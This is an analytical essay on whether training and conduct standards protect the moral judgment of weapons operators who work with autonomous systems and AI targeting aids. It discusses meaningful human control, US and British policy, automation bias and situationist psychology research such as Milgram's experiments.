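# Whether military training and conduct standards protect the moral judgment of weapons operators

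## Weapons operators and the pressures on their judgment

A weapons operator is anyone whose decision or approval leads directly to the use of a weapon. This includes an infantryman with a rifle, but most of the debate about human control concerns people such as the crew of an armed drone or an officer who approves targets on a screen. They work far from the harm, under orders and often under time pressure, and many now act on a computer's recommendation. Any of these conditions can weaken moral judgment. The usual reply is that rigorous training and strict conduct standards will ensure that operators still make a real decision. Conduct standards are the binding rules, codes and procedures for operators, together with the supervision and penalties that enforce them.

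Weapons operators must follow both the law of armed conflict and their own force's rules of engagement. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs whom and what a force may attack and what precautions it must take. Rules of engagement are the force's own orders on when and how its members may use force.

### Three operators

British crews flew armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan from May 2008, and by October 2012 they had used 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs, according to a ministerial answer cited in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law. The minister stressed that the Reaper is not autonomous, because it releases weapons only on the crew's command, and that crews follow the same rules of engagement as the pilots of manned British aircraft. A drone crew may be able to watch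 a target for a long time before firing, but does so from far away.

Missiles and rockets can arrive too fast for an air-defence crew to target them one by one, so the machine selects the targets. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, counted at least 30 countries with defences that can fire without a button press for each target. The crew decides when to switch the system on, monitors it and switches it off if the situation changes. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two coalition aircraft and killed the pilots.

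The officer who approves targets works with a decision support system, which is software that sorts information and recommends targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how it highlights images for analysts to review and then carries a strike request up the chain of command. With it, roughly 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000. Army leaders want firing units to choose or dismiss a thousand targets an hour. At that pace, 20 people who did nothing else would each have 72 seconds per decision.

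Some Israeli intelligence officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds approving an individual strike, according to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*. They were using Lavender, a system that ranks people in Gaza by their likely links to militant groups. One officer quoted by TRT World handled dozens of targets a day and felt useless "apart from being a stamp of approval". The army says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. Both accounts could be true, since an army can order an independent check and leave its analysts no time to make one.

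### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons classify human control by the person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines three positions. With a human in the loop, the system can apply force only after a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without needing authorisation, but a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody authorises, supervises or intervenes.

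Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, use a finer scale of five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Set beside the loop terms, it looks like this:

| Level | Who does what | Place in the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In | Reaper crew |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | In | Staff choosing among targets in Maven |
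| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack | In | Officer signing off a machine-ranked list |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort | On | Air-defence crew in automatic mode |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals from the planning stage | Out | Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars |

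A crew can quickly change a weapon's level of automation. Since the 1980s, Patriot has been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once its operators activate that mode (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026).

Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not agreed legal categories, and they are a poor guide to how much a person actually decides. Human Rights Watch recognised this early and classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to count. The Cipher Brief raises the same concern about having a human in the loop in Ukraine, where a person formally authorises each attack but faces more targets than anyone could review. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, but his promise does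 not establish how much thought they will give each decision.

Operator training is mostly irrelevant to out-of-the-loop weapons, because they have no operator at the moment of attack. Training can still affect the decision to launch. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that investigators believe operators directed the drone to the station and its software then chose the specific target, probably the propane tanks. If so, the last decision a person made was to choose the petrol station.

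### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that the use of force be a person's own decision, made with enough understanding, time and power to intervene. The phrase dates from April 2013. A month earlier, a British minister had assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 replied that this assurance guaranteed very little, since a human sets some parameters of even a fully autonomous weapon's mission. It asked for meaningful control over individual attacks and named three requirements. The operator needs adequate information about the target area, why the object was suggested as a target, and the likely effects of the attack. The operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

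The phrase spread quickly, partly because it was vague. In *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that speakers were dropping the words "individual attacks" and leaving it unclear what the human was supposed to control. Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes tried to make the phrase more specific in an April 2016 briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. From these premises they derive four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology;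 accurate information for the user; timely human action with the chance to intervene; and accountability.

Horowitz and Scharre approached the concept from current military practice. They borrow the example of a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but nobody would call that control. A fighter pilot who shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, yet the pilot weighs what they show against everything else he or she knows. Dependence on a machine is therefore not the defect. Their three elements of meaningful human control are:

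1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators have proper training.

Training is part of the definition, and the US directive on autonomy in weapons already calls for it. Horowitz and Scharre give it a technical purpose, which is to teach operators how the weapon behaves in a given environment and where its limits lie. Amoroso and Tamburrini want much the same from it. But an operator can know a weapon's limits and still give way to an order, a deadline or a display that shows high confidence. States have not yet agreed on what the concept requires in law. In November 2026 they gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, whose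 legal force is undecided, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### What the work can do to judgment

Situational influence is the effect of circumstances such as orders, time pressure, distance or machine advice on a person's conduct, as opposed to the effect of their character or values. A moral-psychological effect is a change in how an operator perceives, feels or judges the morality of using a weapon, caused by the weapon itself or the way people operate it. Five such effects recur in arguments about weapons operators.

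Distance from the victim is the most familiar pressure on an operator's judgment. A person who does not see or hear the result of an act can more easily treat it as a technical task, as when a drone crew fires at a figure on a screen and drives home after the shift. But physical distance does not always make operators feel distant. A crew that has watched one man through a good camera for a week may feel closer to him than a gunner does to people a few miles away.

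Diffusion of responsibility means that each member of a group feels less responsible because others share in the act. Military targeting routinely divides tasks among several people. In a pre-planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders authorise the target, and a pilot who did not help choose it drops the bomb. Horowitz and Scharre insist that each of them remains accountable for their own part. This is a sound rule for assigning responsibility, but we cannot infer from it how responsible each person feels or how carefully each one checks the others' work.

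Moral disengagement refers to the mental steps that let people do harm without blaming themselves, such as renaming the act, as when a crew talks of "servicing a target", or passing responsibility to others. Passing responsibility to a machine is a newer variant. One Israeli intelligence officer, who had lost people in the attack of 7 October 2023, described this effect to interviewers: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is only one person's recollection.

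The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own actions and their results. Orders may weaken it, so that the person acting feels like a conduit for the act. A pilot who releases a bomb at the direction of a ground controller might report this feeling. Unlike diffusion of responsibility, which needs a group, this effect can occur with only one superior and one subordinate.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. For example, an air-defence operator may let an engagement run because the display has labelled a track as a missile, although its speed and course fit a friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the bias gets worse when the human's only role is to override decisions the machine has already made, which is the position of anyone on the loop. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds with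 nothing else to look at has no other evidence to disregard, so this is not automation bias. It may be a worse failure, and it needs a different remedy.

### Perception and willingness

Some of these effects change what an operator perceives, and others change what the operator is willing to do. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates the difference. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing former officials and others familiar with the campaign, that analysts had missed the school or failed to enter it in the targeting database, and that reviewers with outdated information had little reason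 to doubt the target. If that is right, the strike resulted from old records, and nobody in the chain had to be willing to bomb a school. Automation bias, unlike old records, is a psychological effect, but it also gives operators with sound values a false picture of the target.

Moral disengagement makes operators more willing to fire, with an easier conscience, even when they know who is in the building. Distance can affect both perception and willingness, because a poor image makes it harder to tell who is there and easier not to care. Diffusion of responsibility mainly affects willingness, but it can also indirectly impair perception, since people who assume that a colleague has checked tend to look less closely. A weakened sense of agency is harder to classify because it is an experience, but the practical fear is that people who do not feel that an act is their own will be more willing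 to carry it out.

The kind of training that could help depends on whether an operator misidentifies a target or knowingly fires on the wrong one. Lessons in law and ethics address the second problem, but they will not teach anyone to spot a mislabelled aircraft. Practice with a sensor's typical errors may teach that skill, but it will not help an operator who sees a civilian and fires because a superior said so.

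### General improvement and protective effect

Training can improve operators' conduct in two ways, which its defenders seldom distinguish. It may produce a general improvement across situations, or it may have a protective effect, which is the amount by which it reduces the harm that a situational influence does to judgment. The question is whether military training and conduct standards have a protective effect on weapons operators.

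In a hypothetical example, untrained operators wrongly approve 10 of every 100 doubtful targets when they have time to think and 30 when they are in a hurry. Time pressure therefore adds 20 errors per 100 doubtful targets.

| | Errors with time | Errors in a hurry | Cost of time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Course A | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Course B | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Course A is worthwhile because it prevents errors in both conditions, but time pressure harms its graduates' judgment as much as it did before. Only course B makes judgment less dependent on the situation. A study that tested operators only under time pressure would find that both courses reduce errors, but it could not show which one protects judgment from that pressure. The claim that training keeps human control meaningful requires training that works like course B, because the concern is that pressure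 causes errors in decisions the same person would otherwise get right.

Conduct standards can also help by removing pressure on operators instead of relying on them to resist it. An early version of the British Brimstone missile always found its own targets after launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that this did not fit the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target by laser. This supports strict standards, but it is no evidence that a trained person would have withstood the pressure of using the original version.

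Any protective effect of training must also carry over to real operations, a process psychologists call transfer. An operator who learns to question a simulated display in a quiet room, with an instructor watching, may not question a real one at the end of a night shift.

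## What operators are taught and which standards bind them

Leaving a person in charge of a weapon achieves little if that person cannot use the power well. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini call this the problem of the quality of human involvement. They propose training operators to know where the machine is likely to fail, and designing it to give them the information they need to notice when it does.

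### Three roles for the operator

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the operator from the main arguments against autonomous weapons. As a fail-safe, the operator stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive damage. The operator is also accountable, so that a court can hold someone responsible if an attack breaks the law. Finally, the operator is a moral agent. They think a decision to kill should rest with someone who shares the victim's humanity, because a person cannot appeal to the humanity of a machine.

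These roles make very different demands on the operator. A fail-safe has to notice the mistake in time, so automation bias can defeat this role completely. Accountability requires much less thought. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds can still be held accountable for it, and a force could fill this role on paper with people who barely look at the target. Moral agents have to understand that they are deciding whether someone dies, and moral disengagement or a weakened sense of agency would erode that understanding.

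The training that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose mainly serves the fail-safe role. Operators would learn the known and likely limits of a weapon's autonomous functions. For example, the weapon may perform worse when the enemy also has autonomous systems, a situation that designers find hard to model. This instruction would be part of a broader effort to teach personnel to use advanced technology without giving up their own judgment or succumbing to automation bias. Amoroso and Tamburrini offer no syllabus for that effort and report no trial of it.

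They set two requirements for design. Interpretability means that operators can access the information the machine is using, in a form they can understand. Explainability means that the machine shows the basis for what it suggests or is about to do. A display that only draws a red box around a truck meets neither requirement. It would come closer if it also showed the video and indicated that the classification was based on the truck's shape and its position beside a launch site.

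In 2019 deep neural networks generally met neither requirement. Amoroso and Tamburrini concluded that weapons that fail them are incompatible with meaningful human control, and on their account operator training could not change that. They made some allowance for defences against sudden attacks, where a person may be too slow to follow the machine's reasoning. For these they suggested simpler aids, such as colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

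Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think that training and design together are a "panacea". They put more weight on rules about which decisions a person must make. By default, a person would either select the target or choose among targets that a program suggests. States could agree on exceptions in which the machine selects the target and a person only approves or vetoes it. Their proposed treaty has separate sections on training, control by design and control in use. The training section would impose a modest duty on states to make commanders and users aware of the limits of autonomous targeting. The claim that training is a reason to accept a thousand approvals an hour is much stronger than theirs.

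### Law, orders and rules of engagement

Every operator in a regular force should have had some instruction in the law of armed conflict, because treaties require it. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require states to include the subject in their programmes of military instruction. The First Additional Protocol of 1977, which the United States has not ratified, adds that commanders must make sure their subordinates know their obligations and states must make legal advisers available to commanders. None of these treaties specifies hours of instruction or requires a test. The Pentagon's directive on the law of war, 2311.01, ties instruction to each person's duties, so a targeting officer should get a different course from a cook.

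The core rules of the law of armed conflict can be taught in an afternoon. An attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. Applying these rules is much harder than learning them, because an operator has to estimate how many people are in a building and how reliable the report about it is.

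Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law and may, for example, require a senior officer's approval for certain targets. Forces usually keep their current rules secret, so outsiders can rarely check what an operator has learned. A government can change these rules much faster than it can retrain its operators.

Soldiers must also refuse some orders. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders escapes responsibility only if they had a legal obligation to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The US *Manual for Courts-Martial* similarly denies the defence of superior orders to an accused who knew the order was unlawful, or who should have known it as a person of ordinary sense and understanding. But it also lets a subordinate presume that an order is lawful, and warns that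 anyone who disobeys does so at their own peril unless the order is patently illegal.

The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders offers little help to a weapons operator with a false picture of the target. An order to shoot a prisoner is manifestly unlawful, but an order to strike a building that the target file lists as a barracks is not, even if the file is ten years old and the building is now a clinic. Operators who work from a screen mostly get orders of the second kind, and they depend on the chain of command for nearly everything they know about the target. The duty is aimed at a willingness to do obvious wrong, and it leaves the most junior people involved with the personal risk of refusing an order that may be lawful.

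### The training clauses of Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires the military services to certify that their operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The training must equip them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to follow the law and the rules of engagement. The services must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

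Before the department fields a new autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must also verify that the training, interface and doctrine demonstrably allow operators to exercise this judgment. This check is important because it requires evidence about the operators as well as the hardware. But the directive does not define what would count as a demonstration.

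The directive does not define "appropriate judgment" either. The phrase dates from the original directive of 2012, and Scharre (2023) noted that the revision left it unchanged. The Arms Control Association criticised the revised text for again failing to clarify it. Without a definition, each service decides what it is certifying. The directive sets no course hours, syllabus or pass mark, and it does not mention automation bias. A service could comply by testing its operators in a quiet classroom, without time pressure and with a machine that makes no errors.

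The directive also covers fewer operators than its title suggests:

| Operator | Certification of training | Senior check before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Crew defending a base or ship against missiles | Required | Not normally required, because supervised local defences are exempt |
| Drone crew guiding a missile by laser | Not required for that missile, because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides | Not required |
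| Officer approving targets in separate planning software | Probably not required, because the directive excludes systems that are not weapons | Probably not required |

The best-known American directive on human judgment over weapons has little to do with how the officer at the targeting screen learns to judge, although other rules apply to weapons operators and drone crews certainly receive training. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in June 2026, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change".

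In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the certification of operators, which is still required.

The directive may be out of date. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, mentions a June 2026 presidential memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That deadline passed in September, and it is unclear whether a new version is in force.

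NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting in English, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The revision envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move operators from in the loop to on the loop. It also adds material on reducing civilian harm and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If such systems come into use, operators will need to be good at interrupting a machine that has already started to act, and a course built around approving targets would give them little practice at this.

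### British policy and the UN talks

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, so unlike the American directive, it clearly applies to decision support systems. It applies five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The principle of understanding requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs to an appropriate degree, and the means of understanding to be an explicit part of the design. This resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's pairing of training and design. Another principle requires clear human responsibility and a defined means of control. JSP 936 does not specify training hours for operators, and its requirement depends as much on how "appropriate" is interpreted as the American directive's does.

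At the UN, states discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts has a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus. The group's 2023 report lists appropriate training and instructions for human operators among the measures states should take when necessary, along with limits on a weapon's targets and on the duration and area of its use. The chair's later drafts center on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

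The review conference of November 2026 extended the talks by two years without producing a treaty, so for now no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons governs how states train their operators. The 2023 wording is so general that almost any government with an operator course could claim to meet it.

### Who upholds the standards

The United States has published more than most countries about how it supervises operators and enforces its standards. Since early 2025, it has weakened several of these arrangements.

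In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. That September he told senior officers that the department would cut mandatory training and would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement". Whether any operator now gets worse legal advice or fewer hours of legal training depends on how the services carried out these changes.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who say the administration lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. If so, more junior people now make some of these decisions, with fewer people above them to catch a mistake. Training would then have to make up for the lost supervision.

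The Pentagon has also dismantled much of its civilian-protection work. In 2022 it adopted an action plan on civilian harm that it was supposed to complete by the end of 2025. In May 2026 its inspector general found that it had not fully achieved any of the plan's main objectives. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, an Arabic account of The Intercept's reporting on the review, adds that the department stopped funding a platform for tracking civilian harm and stopped holding the plan's steering meetings. It also reassigned or lost many of its civilian-harm specialists, including core staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained American forces to avoid civilian casualties. The inspector general warned that the department might not be complying with its own policies, which are based on federal law.

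Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's assessments of civilian harm until he lost the post, called the review a whitewash. He believes the department tried to shut the programme down at once and that the inspector general ignored this. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut key staff and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to figures from that investigation, relayed in Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, the centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, went from 10 to one.

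The centre, however, reported expanding its training despite the cuts to its budget and staff, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). It could have done so through larger classes or online courses, but a count of courses or students would not show whether nine people can teach as well as 40. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that some of what was cut may be restored.

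Congress in turn oversees the Pentagon, but some congressional leaders know little about how the military uses AI. During the Iran war, a reporter asked Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, whether a person always takes part in approving strikes. Rogers replied, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," and added that he was not looking for that level of detail, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

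At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). That month Joseph Chapa, a philosopher who flew Predator drones for the US Air Force, called in Congress for more AI education. His proposal fits the directive's emphasis on understanding a system's limits, though it would not give operators more time to check.

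The Pentagon would struggle to provide that education now. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's responsible-AI work in October 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence*, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. The Responsible AI Division, which helps manage education on the Pentagon's guidelines, had filled three of its 10 posts, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

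GAO also surveyed officials on 10 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some were at an early stage. The tenets are also weaker than rules because they come from a 2021 memo, and the director of the GAO review pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and on the council but had not acted on them by 22 October.

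More staff would not settle what the courses should teach. GAO says the 2022 plan aims to build trust in AI and overcome hesitancy so that the forces adopt it faster. This makes sense if people are refusing to use reliable tools. But operators prone to automation bias trust such tools too much, and a good course would try to preserve some hesitancy. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that service members need to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine. A course that aims to increase trust could lead graduates to use AI more but make them worse at spotting its mistakes.

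## The theoretical case that training works, and the case that situations defeat it

Training protects operators' judgment only if something they learned still works under pressure. The five main candidates are knowledge of the rules, drilled habits, a professional identity, rehearsal under stress and fear of penalties. Each could counter some of the work's effects on judgment, but not all of them.

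### Five ways training could protect

Operators who know the rules can recognise an unlawful order, and they know that a superior's approval does not end their own duty to take precautions. This works against moral disengagement and diffusion of responsibility, because people find it harder to pass on a duty they know is theirs. Peter Olsthoorn argues in *Ethics for Drone Operators* that clear rules can also turn an apparent dilemma into a test of integrity, in which the operator knows the right course and only has to resist pressure to do something else. But knowing the rules does not reduce automation bias, since an operator can apply them correctly to the wrong facts.

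Drill can make a response automatic. If an air-defence crew has practised checking every track's speed and altitude until they do it without deciding to, they will probably do it more reliably under time pressure than they would remember and apply a principle. The check also directly counters automation bias. Drill could reduce diffusion of responsibility too, if each crew member has to report their own check aloud. But it will not make a distant victim seem more real, and it may weaken the sense of agency, since people who act automatically are less likely to think of the act as their own.

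People with a strong professional identity will not consider certain acts. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) describes ideals such as courage, honour and compassion as part of what separates soldiers from mercenaries and criminals. Operators who see themselves this way have a reason to refuse such acts even if they forget the rule or expect no punishment. This should help against moral disengagement and a weakened sense of agency, but it does not prevent operators from believing a wrong label on a screen.

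Professional identity can also worsen diffusion of responsibility. Olsthoorn observes that military codes are mostly about colleagues and the organisation, and that the US Army defines respect partly as trusting that other people have done their jobs. An officer who respects colleagues in that sense will check their work less.

Rehearsal under stress exposes operators to deadlines, fatigue or an insistent superior before they face them in real operations. Instructors can also plant machine errors in an exercise, so that operators miss some and find out afterwards. Such training is the most direct remedy for time pressure and automation bias, but it may do little about distance, because nobody dies in a simulator. Vallor doubts that simulations are rich or morally serious enough to produce real virtue. Her doubt matters more for willingness than for perception, because a drone crew's simulator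 can show almost exactly what a real crew sees, but the trainees know that the figures on the screen are not people.

Fear of penalties gives operators a selfish reason to check, and it reduces diffusion of responsibility if everyone knows who will be held responsible for the decision. It cannot prevent a mistake that operators do not know they are making. It could also encourage automation bias, because officers can blame the machine for a mistake if they followed it but not if they overrode it.

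### The situationist argument

Situationism is the view that people's circumstances influence what they do more than their character does. Applied to weapons operators, it yields an argument against relying on training:

1. Situations strongly shape conduct, often more than character or values do.
2. Weapon interfaces, and the organisations that use them, create situations that make it easier to do harm.
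3. Operators usually do not notice this influence.
4. Resolve and good values do not help against an influence that a person does not notice.
5. Therefore, training that works by strengthening resolve and values will not protect operators' judgment.

### How strongly situations shape conduct

The most famous evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale who began his obedience experiments in 1961. He told participants they were helping to study the effect of punishment on learning. He instructed each one to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage in steps of 15 volts to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Whenever a participant hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. In the first published version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

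Milgram then varied the situation. 40% of participants continued to the highest shock when the victim was in the same room, and 30% did when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, about 21% obeyed fully. When participants did only a supporting task and someone else pressed the switch, 93% stayed to the end. These variations are more relevant to weapons operators than the headline figure because a drone crew is far from the victim and in constant contact with superiors, and each member does only part of the job.

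The philosopher John Doris drew on experiments like these in *Lack of Character* (2002). He argues that few people have a trait such as compassion that shows reliably across different situations, although they may have narrower ones, such as being honest in exams. One study he discusses bears on both time pressure and ethical instruction. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus to give a short talk, and had a man slump groaning in a doorway on their route. Among students who thought they had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger, but the topic made no significant difference to whether they helped.

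Doris and Dominic Murphy applied situationism to war in *From My Lai to Abu Ghraib* (2007). They argue that combat and military life can badly degrade soldiers' ability to recognise moral considerations and act on them. They conclude that many soldiers who commit atrocities have an excuse.

Later research has weakened the evidence from Milgram's experiments but has not overturned it. Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied the recordings and papers at Yale, reported in 2013 that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder. She also reported that many participants suspected the shocks were fake, and anyone who did not believe in the shocks was not choosing to hurt someone. But in Jerry Burger's 2009 version, which stopped at 150 volts, 70% of participants were ready to continue, not far below the 82.5% who went past that point in Milgram's experiment.

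Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher accept that participants in Milgram's experiments continued, but dispute the reason. They think participants identified with the experimenter and believed in the science. As evidence, they note that participants tended to refuse when given the prompt most like an order, which told them they had no choice. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the greater risk in a targeting cell is an officer who believes in the mission, and a strong professional identity could add to that risk.

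The experiments are also consistent with character having a large influence on behavior. A third of Milgram's participants refused to finish. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the results of several classic situational experiments, including Milgram's, into correlations and got values of around 0.4, roughly the upper limit that critics of personality research had set for the influence of traits.

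A bigger problem for the argument against training is that nobody had trained these participants for what they faced. Milgram's results show how a situation affects untrained people, but not whether training would have reduced the effect. The theology students come closest to a trained group, but they had studied compassion without practising stopping to help when they were late.

In *War Crimes* (2019), Matthew Talbert and Jessica Wolfendale reject the situationist account of atrocity. They argue that a situation affects people through their interpretation of it, which depends on their beliefs, goals and values. Soldiers who torture a prisoner may believe that the torture is necessary and that the prisoner deserves it. Talbert and Wolfendale hold that such soldiers can be blameworthy even if they sincerely hold these beliefs and learned them from their unit.

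Whether training protects moral judgment depends more on psychology than on the dispute over blame, which does not settle the question because penalties might deter people who would not deserve them. If situations work through people's beliefs, training that changes those beliefs can change how those situations affect them, for better or worse.

### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, gave the best-known account of how an interface could make it easier to do harm. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she calls the effect a moral buffer, psychological distancing that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. She argues that accountability could erode if a computer system diminishes its users' sense of moral agency, and that the danger is greater if they see the interface as a legitimate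 authority. Her earlier article, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, examined the design of interfaces for weapons that do not need constant supervision.

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who developed the theory of moral disengagement, described steps that could produce such a buffer. People can rename the harm, pass on responsibility for it, ignore its consequences, or regard the victim as less than human. A targeting screen can make these steps easier without anyone intending it, because the target is a number on a machine's list, several people share the approval, and the dead are out of sight. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and colleagues, students chose stronger shocks for people they had heard described as animals, and also when they shared responsibility for the choice. As in Milgram's experiments, nobody received the shocks.

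Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, connect autonomous weapons to the history of systematic killing. They rely on three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified in his work on mass violence:

- Authorisation: people are readier to condone violence that a legitimate authority has ordered or tacitly approved.
- Routinisation: people make fewer decisions at which a moral question could arise, and they concentrate on the details of the job.
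- Dehumanisation: people stop applying moral rules to the victims.

Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons strengthen all three. They treat automation bias as a kind of authorisation, in which operators who cannot follow a computation defer to it as they would to a superior. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that the system also shapes what operators who remain in the loop notice and how they decide, so it is a mistake to see them simply as users of a neutral tool.

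These arguments make it plausible that interfaces create a moral buffer, but they include no measurement of one. Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility. Renic and Schwarz reason mainly from historical cases such as colonial wars, the Nazi camps and Vietnam, and they deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide. The case they discuss that is closest to the work of weapons operators is the American drone programme. An intelligence source said that people in the programme stopped using the name of a person they were tracking, who became "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Renic and Schwarz concede in a note that this dehumanisation occurred mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts describe drone strikes as intimate and psychologically hard on the crews.

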